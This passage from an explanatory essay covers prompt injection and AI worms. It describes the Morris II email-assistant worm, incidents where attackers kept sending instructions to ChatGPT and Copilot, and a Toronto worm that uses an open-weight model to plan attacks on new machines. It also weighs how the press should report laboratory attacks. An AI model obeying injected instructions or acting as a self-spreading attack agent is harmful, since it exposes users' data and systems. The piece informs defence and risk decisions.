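Companies have closed particular routes of attack, as Mistral did, but prompt injection still worked in 2026. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a longer study with the same title as the Schneier post, surveys 36 incidents and traces a shift from single prompts to attacks with several steps. In two of the incidents, against ChatGPT in October 2024 and Microsoft Copilot in January 2026, the attacker could keep sending the model new instructions after the first break-in. The survey lists successful attacks but not how many attempts failed, so it can't show whether prompt injection has become harder.

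Morris II has stayed in the laboratory. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues expected such worms to appear in real products within a few years, "maybe even in the next two-three years". In August 2026 *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* still treated their work as proof that such a worm was feasible, not as evidence that one existed on public email systems.

In June 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto demonstrated another AI worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026). Unlike the earlier one, it doesn't need its victims to use an AI assistant. It breaks into ordinary computers and uses them to run an open-weight language model, which examines each new target and works out how to attack it. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so people could stop them by patching the flaws those attacks exploited.

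Guan and colleagues tested the worm inside a closed virtual network. Gary McGraw, head of the AI security nonprofit Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Fortune (2026) that even smaller open-weight models were now good enough to run a worm.

This makes the general warning about AI worms look more reasonable than it did in 2024, but it doesn't confirm the forecast about Morris II. A company could protect its email assistant perfectly against prompt injection and still be vulnerable to the Toronto worm.

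### Should reporters cover laboratory attacks?

One objection to stories like these is that a laboratory demonstration can make a threat seem more imminent than it is. The researchers choose the target, often build it themselves, and may leave out defences that a real company would have. Raconteur, a business publication, argued that fear, uncertainty and doubt shouldn't determine how companies respond to Morris II. An expert it quoted thought a government could probably build an AI worm, but could use it only once before people developed defences.

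The story about Morris II seems to have included the necessary caution. SoS-VO's summary, *Here Come the AI Worms*, says that the researchers used test environments and that nobody had yet seen such a worm in the wild. The story's headline and the research paper's title were much less cautious. Burgess's post announcing the story said the worm could steal data and send spam, without mentioning that it had done so only in a test.

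Mistral fixed the LeChat problem more than a month before Burgess's story, after the researchers had contacted it privately. The case therefore gives only limited support to the usual defence of early coverage, which is that it presses companies to fix flaws before criminals use them. The prospect of publication may have encouraged Mistral to act quickly, but there's no direct evidence of that.

Coverage is probably more useful when no single company can fix the problem. Mistral could stop LeChat from loading images, but a business that lets an assistant read strangers' emails and reply unsupervised has to decide for itself whether to take that risk. It needs to know about the attack before it installs the assistant, when the only evidence may well come from a laboratory.
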